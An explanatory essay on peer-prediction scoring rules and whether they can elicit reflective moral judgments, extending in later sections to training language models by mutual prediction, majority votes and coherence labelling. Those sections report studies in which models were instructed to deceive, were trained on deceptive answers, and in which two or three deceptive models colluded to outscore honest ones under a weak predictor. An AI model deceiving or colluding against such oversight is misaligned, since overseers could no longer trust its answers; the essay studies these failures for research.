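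This works only if the organiser has thought of every signal that people can read with little effort. Kong and Schoenebeck acknowledge that people could collude on something seemingly irrelevant, such as the third letter of the third word. On moral questions, a likelier signal is a second convention about what thoughtful people are supposed to conclude. A student may know that her ethics lecturers condemn factory farming without having considered their arguments. If the lecturers condemn 38% of the acts that society permits, and students who haven't reflected can identify the lecturers' views with 95% accuracy, those students would earn 0.38 points per question by repeating those views, over seven times what reflective people earn.

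Kong and Schoenebeck suggest a simple two-level version in which some people get only 15 seconds to grade a piece of work and others are expected to grade it carefully. The organiser pays the careful graders for what they add to the quick grades. A moral survey could likewise collect snap judgments from one group and pay another group for what it adds after a week of thought. Kong and Schoenebeck also suggest treating stereotypes about race or sex as low-effort signals, like the quick grades, which might make crowdsourced judgments fairer.

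If there is only one question, the organiser has to ask for forecasts too. People earn more for accurately forecasting the answers at each level, and they lose money if their forecasts differ from those of someone who reports the same signals. An expert can forecast both the careful and the careless answers, so she earns more. This version also requires a common prior.

Under Kong and Schoenebeck's rule, honest reporting pays best whatever the others do, provided people answer a very large number of questions. But someone who makes no effort and reports nothing also counts as honest, so this result doesn't guarantee that anyone thinks about the questions. The result about effort assumes that each person expects the others to make as much effort as is worthwhile for them and to answer honestly. She then does best by doing the same, if the rule's weights are high enough for at least two people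 to find the most demanding work worthwhile. Kong and Schoenebeck proved these results mathematically but did not test them on people.

#### Who can predict whom?

Reflective people may well be able to predict unreflective moral answers. Someone who gave up meat after a philosophy course can remember what she used to say about it. But the arguments may now seem so obvious to her that she overestimates how many people accept them, and someone raised vegetarian has no earlier opinion to remember. An organiser could test this by asking people who have studied a question, and people who haven't, to predict a third group's snap judgments.

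Even if reflective people did better, moral questions would still differ from the Florida example, where someone who learns that experts say Maine will usually change her answer. A committed meat-eater can know exactly what a vegetarian philosopher will say and still disagree. She can also earn money by forecasting the philosopher's answer, so a good forecast doesn't show that she has reflected, let alone that reflection has changed her mind.

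In many disputes, each side also thinks that only it has reflected. An opponent of abortion may think defenders have absorbed their friends' views without considering the fetus, while a defender may think opponents are repeating what they heard in church. Each can predict the other's answer and still consider it less careful.

This would cause trouble for the version of Kong and Schoenebeck's rule that derives the ranking from participants' answers. It ranks one set of answers above another if somebody gives the first as her own and the second as the less careful view. If each side of the abortion debate gives the other's answers as the less careful view, each set ranks above the other. Honest reporting can still pay when the ranking is mistaken, but the organiser can no longer use the ranking to tell which side has thought harder. If the organiser sets the ranking instead, payments depend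 on the organiser's own opinion about who has reflected.

### Scoring forecasters against each other

Reciprocal scoring starts with people who are likely to think carefully. Karger and colleagues propose recruiting forecasters with strong track records, dividing them into separate teams, and paying each forecaster for coming close to the other team's median forecast. *Mantic Monday 11/15*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains the idea in terms of focal points: if all the teams expect the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the stable choice.

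Without that expectation, they could all settle on a lazy answer. In the earlier case of three forecasters who win only by giving the same figure, Karger and colleagues show that one conscientious forecaster can be enough to prevent this. If the others know that somebody will do the research, and believe that anyone who does it will reach the same figure, they can win only by doing it too. On moral questions, the second condition is the harder one to meet, because careful people often reach different conclusions, as they do about abortion.

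#### The trial

Karger and colleagues tested the idea in June 2021 on questions that would soon have answers, such as the number of Covid-19 cases, the weather and oil prices on 30 June. They analysed forecasts from 1,284 people recruited online, whom they had randomly divided into three groups:

- The first group could win $100 prizes for forecasts close to the actual outcomes, using the squared-error rule described earlier.
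- The second could win the same prizes for forecasts close to those of an expert panel.
- The control group entered a lottery for the prizes, so accuracy made no difference.

The researchers adjusted the error scores so that the control group's mean was zero, with lower scores meaning better forecasts. The median score was −0.53 for people paid by outcomes, −0.52 for people paid by reciprocal scoring and −0.34 for the control group. The difference between the first two groups could easily be due to chance, but both clearly beat the control group. On a second measure, which also counted how well people judged their own uncertainty, the reciprocal scoring group did slightly but significantly worse than the group paid by outcomes (−0.51 versus −0.61). Both groups spent more time on the survey than the control group.

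Lehmann points out that the participants predicted a reference panel, rather than being divided into teams that predicted each other. The panel consisted of 17 "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments, who were competing for prizes based on the actual outcomes. The trial therefore shows that people work harder when they have to predict a panel they can expect to be accurate, but not that two teams with no outcome to predict would keep each other accurate.

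A second study came closer to that situation. Two teams of experienced forecasters estimated how various policies would affect American Covid-19 deaths. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. But in an anonymous survey afterwards, 7 of 19 forecasters said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief. The forecasters' median estimate of total deaths in 2020, without any new policy, was 280,000. We know this was too low only because the actual deaths were counted, at just under 379,000.

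#### A reference group with a shared outlook

For a moral question, the organiser might ask forecasters what share of Americans would call eating meat wrong after a month of balanced reading and discussion. If the organiser can sometimes put a sample of people through such a month, scoring the forecasts against the result is better than reciprocal scoring. Reciprocal scoring becomes useful when the question is about reflection more ideal than the organiser could arrange.

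Karger and colleagues assume that each forecaster's research gives her an estimate that may be too high or low but is right on average. If the true share is 25%, but the forecasters on both teams are mostly vegetarians and tend to arrive at 45%, the teams will agree as closely as unbiased ones would and earn just as much. A forecaster who suspects the right answer is 25% will still do better to say 45%.

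Karger and colleagues expect forecasters to adjust their answers if they think their peers are biased. Their solution is to recruit people whose past forecasts were accurate. But a good record on elections and epidemics may not carry over to moral reflection. An organiser could build a more relevant record by scoring forecasts of what real discussion groups conclude, although this would still favour people who are good at predicting ordinary discussions.

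Choosing teams with opposing outlooks doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose one team expects 20% of people to condemn eating meat after reflection, the other expects 70%, and everyone knows this. If either team answers honestly, members of the other earn more by matching its figure than by giving their own. The teams are in equilibrium only when they give the same figure, and the payment doesn't depend on whether that figure is right.

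Reciprocal scoring also discourages people from using information that the other team lacks. Karger and colleagues give the example of an article in an uncommon language. Their remedy is to use large teams that share what they find. If each of the 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5%. A new moral argument may be much harder to find. If each person has a 0.1% chance of thinking of it, the other team will miss it 95% of the time, and someone who does think of it will score better by forecasting as if she hadn't.

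*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Tetlock and colleagues, 2022) suggests extending the method to judgments such as how insightful an explanation is. A moral version could pay people for predicting which arguments another team will find most insightful. That might draw attention to a good new argument, but a team whose members share an outlook would presumably be most impressed by arguments for what they already believe.

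### A market that settles itself

Ordinary prediction markets pay out when an event happens or fails to happen. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, replace the event with the forecast of a later trader, who has more information because she can see all the earlier forecasts. Their preferred version works like this:

1. Traders arrive one at a time, see the previous forecasts, and give their own probability that the answer is yes.
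2. After each forecast, the market closes with some small fixed probability.
3. The last few traders receive a flat fee.
4. Everyone else gains or loses according to how far she moved the market towards or away from the final forecast, measured with the logarithmic score.

A trader who raises the market's forecast from 50% to 60% gains 0.10 points if the final forecast is 80% and loses 0.10 if it is 30%.

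#### When honesty pays

A trader might try to mislead the people who come after her. Srinivasan and colleagues give an example in which the first trader believes the probability is 49%, and the second has hardly any information of her own. If the organiser simply scores the first trader's forecast against the second's, the first trader gets −0.69 for honestly reporting 49%. If she says 99%, the second trader believes her and says about 99%, which raises the first trader's score to −0.06. If the organiser hides the first forecast from the second trader, the first trader instead does better by moving her answer towards the probability everyone started with.

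The solution is to put enough traders with information of their own between a trader and the one who determines her pay. Their information gradually drowns out any attempt to mislead. Honest forecasting is then an equilibrium under these conditions:

- Traders care only about their average earnings, reason by Bayes' rule, and know that the others do too.
- They share a common prior.
- Different signals lead to different forecasts, so later traders can work out what earlier ones knew.
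- Once the true answer is fixed, one trader's signal reveals nothing about another's.
- Every trader has at least a minimum amount of information, and nobody has a nearly conclusive signal.

How many traders have to come in between depends mostly on how much each of them knows. Srinivasan and colleagues' formula gives a number large enough to guarantee that a trader's best guess of the final forecast is within one percentage point of her own belief. If each person's private judgment is right 90% of the time, that number is 11. It rises to 45 if each is right 70% of the time, and to 149 at 60%.

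Uninformative equilibria still exist, but almost no trader profits from them. If every trader says there is a 4% chance that eating meat is wrong, the traders after the first don't improve on the previous forecast, so they earn nothing apart from the flat fees at the end. The first trader is an exception because she moves the market from its starting point to 4%.

If each trader's pay depends on the forecast made a fixed even number of places later, instead of on the last trader's forecast, traders can alternate between forecasts of 0% and 100%. Each trader then reverses the previous forecast but exactly matches the one that determines her pay, which in theory earns her an infinite amount.

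#### Moral questions and a moving market

Signals must be independent once the true answer is fixed, and this condition is the hardest to meet on moral questions. Suppose 20 traders judge whether breaking promises to the dead is wrong, and 14 think it is. If each trader believes that everyone's private judgment is independently right 70% of the time, a market that starts at 50% will reach 99.9%. If they all got their opinions from the same few preachers, their judgments are much weaker evidence, but the market will still settle at 99.9% and reward those who moved it there.

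But such a market could reward a dissenter whose view others later adopt. Suppose it stands at 4% on the claim that eating meat is wrong, and she raises it to 30%. She loses 0.20 points if later traders ignore her and it closes at 5%, but gains 1.08 if they come to agree with her and it closes at 60%. If she thinks these are the only possible outcomes, she expects to profit as long as she gives the 60% close more than about a 16% chance.

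The market would have to stay open long enough for people to reconsider, and she would need a way to tell them her reasons, since a forecast of 30% doesn't convey an argument. She would also profit if an advertising campaign moved opinion her way. Srinivasan and colleagues have not yet tested their market on people, and call such tests the most important next step.

### Checking some answers against a trusted judgment

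Srinivasan and colleagues mention that the organiser could also close the market with a group of trusted people. Gao and colleagues use trusted people more directly. In their main example, teaching assistants grade a random sample of the essays that students have graded, and the students' pay for those essays depends on how closely their grades match the assistants' grades. Peer prediction seems a natural way to pay for the unchecked essays, because it uses the information in the other students' grades.

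Gao and colleagues show that paying a flat amount for unchecked reports works at least as well as paying for them by peer prediction. They compare the smallest share of reports the organiser must check under each system. With flat pay, enough checking makes careful and honest work each person's best choice, whatever the others do. With peer prediction, the organiser must check at least as many reports for a weaker result: an honest equilibrium that is better for everyone than any other. The finding requires that, without checks, everybody prefers the equilibrium based on the free signal. They show that it applies to all the universal rules they knew of, under the assumptions about the free signal described earlier.

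Peer prediction rewards people for staying with the crowd, so checks against a trusted judge must make up for that reward as well as for the effort of thinking. In the earlier case, the convention is right on 60% of moral questions and reflective people are right on 70%. Suppose reflection costs 0.02 points per question, the judge is right 90% of the time, and the organiser scores checked answers against the judge's using Dasgupta and Ghosh's formula. A reflective person then averages 0.16 points on a checked question and a conformer 0.072. If unchecked answers earn flat pay, checking 23% of answers is enough to make reflection worthwhile. If the formula also sets the pay for unchecked answers, universal conformity pays better than universal reflection until the organiser checks about 84% of answers.

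Gao and colleagues report that a peer-grading system with checks and flat pay worked well over three years in a large class. They also describe a scheme by de Alfaro and others that arranges students in a tree. Teaching assistants check the students at the top, and those below are paid by peer prediction. If the students at the top have enough reason to be honest, honesty is the only equilibrium in every layer. This result requires every student to know which layer she is in.

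#### What a trusted moral judgment would have to be

A trusted report can contain errors, but Gao and colleagues assume that they don't systematically favour one answer. The careful answer must also agree with the trusted report more often than the effortless one does, by enough that the extra reward outweighs the effort. This second condition fails in our example if the convention is right 80% of the time. A conformer is then right 77% of the time, so she agrees with the trusted judge more often than a reflective person does, and no amount of checking will make her reflect.

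Gao and colleagues note that if the free signal matched the true quality perfectly, an organiser wouldn't want people to make the effort. The same holds in our example if the organiser wants one accurate answer from each person. But as we saw earlier, a large group of people who reflect independently can together be more accurate than the convention. To encourage this reflection, the organiser could combine the checks with Kong and Schoenebeck's idea and compare only acts that the convention treats alike. A conformer then earns nothing on a checked question, and a reflective person earns 0.10 points.

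The organiser still has to decide whom to trust. If the organiser wants to know what people would think after reflection, the trusted judges could be a representative sample who have spent a month studying the ethics of eating meat. They needn't be right about meat, as long as the month gave both sides a fair hearing. If the organiser wants the correct answer, the judges have to be unbiased about morality itself. To establish that, the organiser would need to know many moral truths already or have some other way to recognise moral expertise. The organiser could choose philosophers, but they disagree with each other, and one who defends eating meat will probably think a panel of vegetarians is biased.

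Participants would also learn from the checks how the panel tends to decide. If they learned that it usually condemns factory farming, they could earn money by predicting its decision without thinking about animals. The panel's past decisions would then serve as a new convention.

Alternatively, the organiser could compare each person's answer with the one that person gives after a month of study. This avoids choosing moral experts and seems close to the idea of a considered judgment. But if people are paid when their two answers match, they can earn the money most easily by refusing to change their minds.

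### Making coordination harder

Hanson's suggestions in his Overcoming Bias post don't require a trusted judge. Besides those described earlier, he recommends choosing participants who learned about the topic in different ways. For eating meat, these might include farmers, slaughterhouse workers, vets and philosophers. They are less likely to share errors, so their agreement would be better evidence than agreement among philosophers alone. But they would all still know that most people eat meat.

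He also suggests choosing people with personal reasons to care about the truth. That makes sense when the question is whether a bridge they have to cross is safe, but on moral questions, the people with the most at stake often have a reason to prefer one answer. A butcher, for example, has a strong interest in whether eating meat is wrong, but would presumably rather hear that it isn't.

He also suggests giving people different, overlapping parts of a question and then combining their answers. One group might judge how much pigs suffer on farms, another how much that suffering matters compared with the pleasure of eating pork, and a third whether one person's purchases affect how many pigs farmers raise. The familiar answer about eating meat would help these people less than it would help people answering the whole question. But the organiser has to decide how to combine the parts. Someone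 who thinks that killing a pig is wrong even if it never suffers would reject this way of dividing the question, however honestly everyone answered.

Hanson isn't sure how much such measures would achieve. He also notes that they are very different from how we usually consult experts. We tend to put standard questions to standard experts who coordinate heavily with each other, and he thinks we do this because we care more about getting the answer other people will get than about getting the true one.

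## Scoring and training language models by mutual prediction

Developers train language models partly by scoring their answers and making high-scoring answers more likely. A program can check a sum, but for many questions the score must come from people or a model acting as a judge. People can give high scores to answers that flatter them or sound convincing, and a model judge can miss a stronger model's errors. Developers who want models to do work that nobody can check therefore face the same problem as an organiser without an answer key.

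Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) proposed using peer prediction to score and train language models in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*. They tested it on questions with known answers, so their results don't show what it would reward on moral questions.

### Scoring an answer by what it helps to predict

The method gives models three roles. The source writes the answer to be scored, and the target answers the same question separately. A third model, the predictor, estimates how likely the target's answer was. (Qiu and colleagues call this model the expert, although it can be far weaker than the others.) Each round works like this:

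1. The predictor reads three earlier questions with the target's answers, then the new question. It assigns a probability to the exact text of the target's new answer.
2. The predictor does the same again, but this time it also sees the source's answers to all four questions.
3. The source's score is the logarithm of the second probability minus the logarithm of the first.

Suppose the target wrote that eating meat is not wrong. If the source's answer raises the predictor's probability for that statement from 60% to 80%, the source scores ln(0.80 ÷ 0.60), or +0.29. If it lowers the probability to 40%, the source scores −0.41. Answers in the experiments were typically 300 to 1,000 words long and consisted mostly of reasoning, so the score depends mainly on how well one model's reasoning predicts another's.

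The participants take turns as source and target. To train a model, Qiu and colleagues pair the highest-scoring answer to each question with the lowest-scoring one and adjust the model to favour the first.

### The two theorems

Theorem 1 assumes that all the models have a common prior. Honesty is then an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher average score. When everyone is honest, a source's average score equals the mutual information between its answer and the target's. Distorting an answer can't add information to it, so lying doesn't raise the score. Here too, swapping all the labels gives the same average score as honesty.

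Theorem 2 allows the models to have different priors, as long as these are independent draws from the same population of priors. It also limits how much the priors can vary. With enough participants and predictors, honesty is then approximately an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can expect to gain more than a small amount by lying. The theorem gives a number of each that is enough:

number needed = 16 × (I + L) ÷ ε × ln [(I + L) ÷ ε + A ÷ δ]

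The quantity I limits how strongly one participant's answer can bear on another's, and L limits how far two priors can disagree about how likely an answer is. Both are logarithms of ratios. A is the number of possible answers, ε is the largest acceptable gain from lying, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails.

Suppose there are two possible answers, one answer can at most double or halve the probability of another, and priors can differ by a factor of ten. If we accept a gain of 0.1 from lying and a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives a requirement of about 2,000 participants and 2,000 predictors. Fewer may be enough in practice, and the training experiment used four participants and one predictor.

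Like the earlier theorems about people, these two treat each participant's own answer as fixed, but training can change that answer. A model that has learned to think more conventionally gives a conventional answer honestly, much like a person who has come to rely on a signal that takes little effort to get.

### Tests on questions with known answers

Qiu and colleagues collected 37,079 questions from 85 domains, including maths, medicine, law and philosophy. They used the correct answers only to check the results. Their models ranged from 135 million to 405 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

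In the training experiment, the researchers first made an 8-billion-parameter model less truthful by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of high- and low-scoring answers, and it recovered most of the accuracy it had lost. The predictor used to score the answers had only 135 million parameters. Asking a model to rate each answer directly from 1 to 10 worked less well, even when that model had 7 billion parameters.

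They also tested how well the two methods could tell honest participants from ones instructed to write false but convincing answers. Judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the predictor. Qiu and colleagues explain that a strong predictor can often work out the answer alone, while a weak one has to rely on the source, so an honest source improves the weak predictor's predictions more and a deceptive one worsens them more.

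A weak predictor is not always best, though, and the wrong predictor can make the method fail badly. In a separate test of how well scores tracked the correctness of individual answers, the correlation was 0.19 with a predictor of 0.5 billion parameters and −0.16 with one of 7 billion. A 7-billion-parameter judge did better than either, at 0.24. Qiu and colleagues recommend trying several predictors on questions with known answers and keeping the best. An organiser who wants correct moral answers has no set of moral questions with uncontroversial answers on which to test the predictors.

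The results also varied by subject. The table shows the correlation between average score and average accuracy, where each data point is one model in one domain.

| Subject | Correlation between score and accuracy |
|---|---|
| Biology | 0.82 |
| Mathematics | 0.80 |
| Physics | 0.75 |
| All science and technical subjects | 0.66 |
| All other subjects | 0.33 |
| Humanities | 0.02 |
| General knowledge | −0.56 |

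Each subject's figure is presumably based on few data points, but the difference between technical subjects and the others is large. Qiu and colleagues suspect that priors differ less in technical subjects.

They don't discuss results for moral questions separately. One of the datasets they used, MMLU, includes moral scenarios, but the task is to identify which acts are clearly wrong by ordinary American moral standards. A high score would show knowledge of those conventional standards.

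#### When the deceivers are not outnumbered

The theorems don't rule out collusion. In one experiment with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter predictor, a single deceptive model scored worse than the honest ones, but two or three deceptive models scored better. With a 0.36-billion-parameter predictor, honest models generally scored better, and the results were mixed only when three of the four participants were deceptive.

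Qiu and colleagues also tested whether the method merely rewards similarity to the majority. They used participants from different model families, in some runs with equal numbers of honest and deceptive models, and weak predictors still did well. This is some evidence that the method does more than reward similarity, but the deceptive models had instructions to lie, which gave the predictor inconsistencies to detect. Models that sincerely share a mistaken moral view would not show those inconsistencies.

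### The common stock of opinion

Language models have much more in common with each other than most human peers do. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) points to overlapping text scraped from the web, similar training objectives and similar methods of turning models into assistants. Their moral answers are correspondingly similar. When *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) tested ten leading models on 3,000 everyday dilemmas, the values expressed in their choices correlated at 0.99 or higher for every pair. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), the models closest to human raters matched the raters' majority judgment on 88% to 89% of ethical cases, while leading models agreed with each other on 91%.

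Models may share an opinion that differs from the local one. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) compared three models' advice on personal dilemmas with survey data from ten countries. Overall, the advice was more individualist than the survey responses, with the largest gap in Nigeria, but in Japan it was less individualist. An answer that fits Nigerian values might therefore be a poor predictor of what other models say.

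Models also share mistakes. If two models both miss a question with three wrong options, they would pick the same wrong option a third of the time by guessing at random. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found substantial agreement on wrong answers, especially among more accurate models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models missed a legal question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84% of questions, compared with 91% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98%.

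Some of the apparent similarity may come from how researchers measure it. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined a well-known claim that models write strikingly similar answers to open-ended prompts. They found that much of the similarity comes from answering the same prompt, though some remains, and that prompting models differently makes their answers more varied.

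#### Does the better-informed model win?

Qiu and colleagues argue, much as Kong and Schoenebeck assume about experts, that a better-informed source can help the predictor imitate a less informed target, but not the other way round. If this holds for moral questions, a reflective model should be able to help predict conventional answers, and having reflected should not lower its score.

We can test this on the earlier list of moral questions, using the case where the convention is right 60% of the time and reflective participants are right 70%. The table shows the source's average score with an ideal predictor that is given everyone's accuracy.

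| What the source's answer conveys | Target follows the convention | Target reflects |
|---|---|---|
| The convention | 0.379 | 0.003 |
| The source's reflective verdict | 0.003 | 0.013 |
| Both | 0.379 | 0.015 |

The two scores of 0.003 are equal because mutual information is symmetric, so the reflective verdict is as informative about the conventional answer as the reverse. A better-informed source gains only if its answer conveys more. A model could convey more by writing that most people accept eating meat, but that it considers the practice wrong because animals suffer.

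Such an answer scores at least as well as a purely conventional one, which supports Qiu and colleagues. But when the targets follow the convention, the reflective part adds less than 0.001 to the score. Training would then give almost no reward for keeping it, and a model that gave only its verdict would score far worse than one that stated the convention. Kong and Schoenebeck's hierarchical payment could give the reflective part more weight, but only if some of the targets are also reflective.

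Adding more models doesn't necessarily help. Theorem 2 treats participants as independent draws from a population, so a larger pool represents that population better. But if all the models in the population learned their moral views from much the same text, a larger pool will more accurately reflect the views in that text.

### Rewards from votes and coherence

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes another method that rewards models for agreement. Several models judge whether another model's answers are correct, and each judge's reward is calculated using determinant mutual information, the rule used earlier for the panel that judged lies in batches of four. With three small models as judges, accuracy was 87% on a set of hard science questions, compared with 78% for the best rival method, and 71% on MMLU, compared with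 60%.

The proof assumes that, once we know the right answer, one model's judgment doesn't help us predict another's. Chen and colleagues consider this natural because the models run separately, but that doesn't remove mistakes that both models learned from the same text. They acknowledge that their method is limited to factual questions.

#### Voting with oneself

A simpler method, described in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), needs only one model. The developer samples many answers to a question, treats the most common one as correct, and rewards every answer that matches it. This is close to output agreement, with the model's other answers as peers.

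Suppose a model calls eating meat permissible in 60% of its attempts and wrong in 40%. In a large sample, "permissible" will almost always win the majority vote, so training rewards only that answer. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, the probability of a model's most likely answer approaches 100%, whether or not the answer is right. The model would become certain that eating meat is permissible without being given any new arguments.

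Researchers have seen this kind of error in maths. *TRUER* (2026) examined the rewards during training and found that 82% of the reward errors in the final stage were rewards for wrong answers. The samples often included correct answers that were outvoted. Even so, *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) argues that majority-vote rewards can steer training much as verified rewards do, though it describes when such methods work as an open question.

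Two papers offer possible repairs. In *CoRE*, Mehrish and Vascon (2026) also consider how similar the attempts' reasoning is and how confident the model was, and they derive a threshold above which a correct minority can beat a larger wrong group. But a conventional moral answer may also come with uniform, confident reasoning. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* instead uses outside tools to check answers, but no tool can check an answer about the ethics of eating meat.

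#### Labels that predict each other

Internal coherence maximization looks for agreement across questions. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. It starts with a pretrained model, which has learned to predict text but hasn't yet been trained as an assistant, and a list of unlabelled claims. The method searches for a set of true-or-false labels with two properties:

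- **Mutual predictability:** the model can predict each label well from all the others.
- **Logical consistency:** the labels don't contradict each other. For example, lying can't be both more and less harmless than honesty.

The search starts with a few random labels, often eight, then adds or revises labels one at a time. It keeps changes that improve the overall score and occasionally keeps one that doesn't. Developers can then train the model on the finished labels.

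Without the consistency check, giving every claim the same label can score well because it makes all the labels easy to predict. This is the counterpart of an uninformative equilibrium in peer prediction. Wen and colleagues almost always got this uniform labeling when they asked which of two responses was more helpful and harmless.

With the check, the method reached 91% accuracy on a test of common misconceptions, compared with 92% for training on the correct labels. This is good evidence that mutual predictability doesn't always favour popular errors. However, models learn from text that often corrects popular misconceptions, and that text contains no comparably settled corrections for disputed moral views.

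The method failed when Wen and colleagues tried to elicit a preference for poems that mention the sun. Nothing available to the model indicated that anyone judged poems this way, so its judgments were no better than chance. A moral standard that hardly anyone has written about might be just as hard to recover. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical reason: methods of this kind favour the set of answers that is jointly most likely according to the pretrained model.

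### Tests on moral questions

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applied internal coherence maximization to moral questions, using four models and three collections of claims. On everyday judgments, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice, every model's labels matched the answer key at least 81% of the time. On a second collection, one model reached 96% for commonsense morality, but two models reached only 60% on questions about which of two outcomes is more pleasant.

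The answer keys came from people recruited online. The first collection explicitly records what its participants thought, whether or not they were right. The second excludes ambiguous items and keeps those on which enough people agreed, for example four out of five. High accuracy on these collections therefore shows that the method can recover common moral opinion. Such filtering tends to remove disputed questions, on which reflection might matter most.

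The third collection gives some support to a more hopeful view. It tests whether models recognise the same human rights for 213 groups, such as refugees, women and poor people. The pretrained models made errors on 12% of the statements and the assistant versions on 10%, but coherent labelling reduced the error rate to 4%. If a model recognises a right for nearly every group, making its labels predict each other can remove an unjustified exception. Philosophers often recommend something similar when they ask people to make their judgments about cases consistent. But the same method could also remove a justified exception, and the answer key here already required equal rights.

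Another risk is that a method may answer a different question from the one it was given. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several unsupervised methods, including one related to internal coherence maximization that needs less compute. When they asked whether political statements were factually correct, most methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead. They also mixed solutions to maths problems with normative political claims. The methods should have been confident about the maths and unsure about the politics, but their confidence was about the same on both.

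Models can also agree because a scenario sounds familiar. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) took moral scenarios that models had rated much as people do and changed a few words. People thought it far less moral to campaign for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners than of wrongfully convicted ones, while the models rated both about the same. If several models fail to respond to the same change in wording, their answers will still predict each other well.

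None of these studies tests whether rewarding mutual prediction moves a model towards or away from considered moral judgment. No published study has tested Qiu and colleagues' method or peer elicitation games on disputed moral questions. Researchers could train one of two copies of a model on mutual prediction scores, then ask both copies questions that people have answered before and after studying arguments on more than one side, including questions about factory farming.
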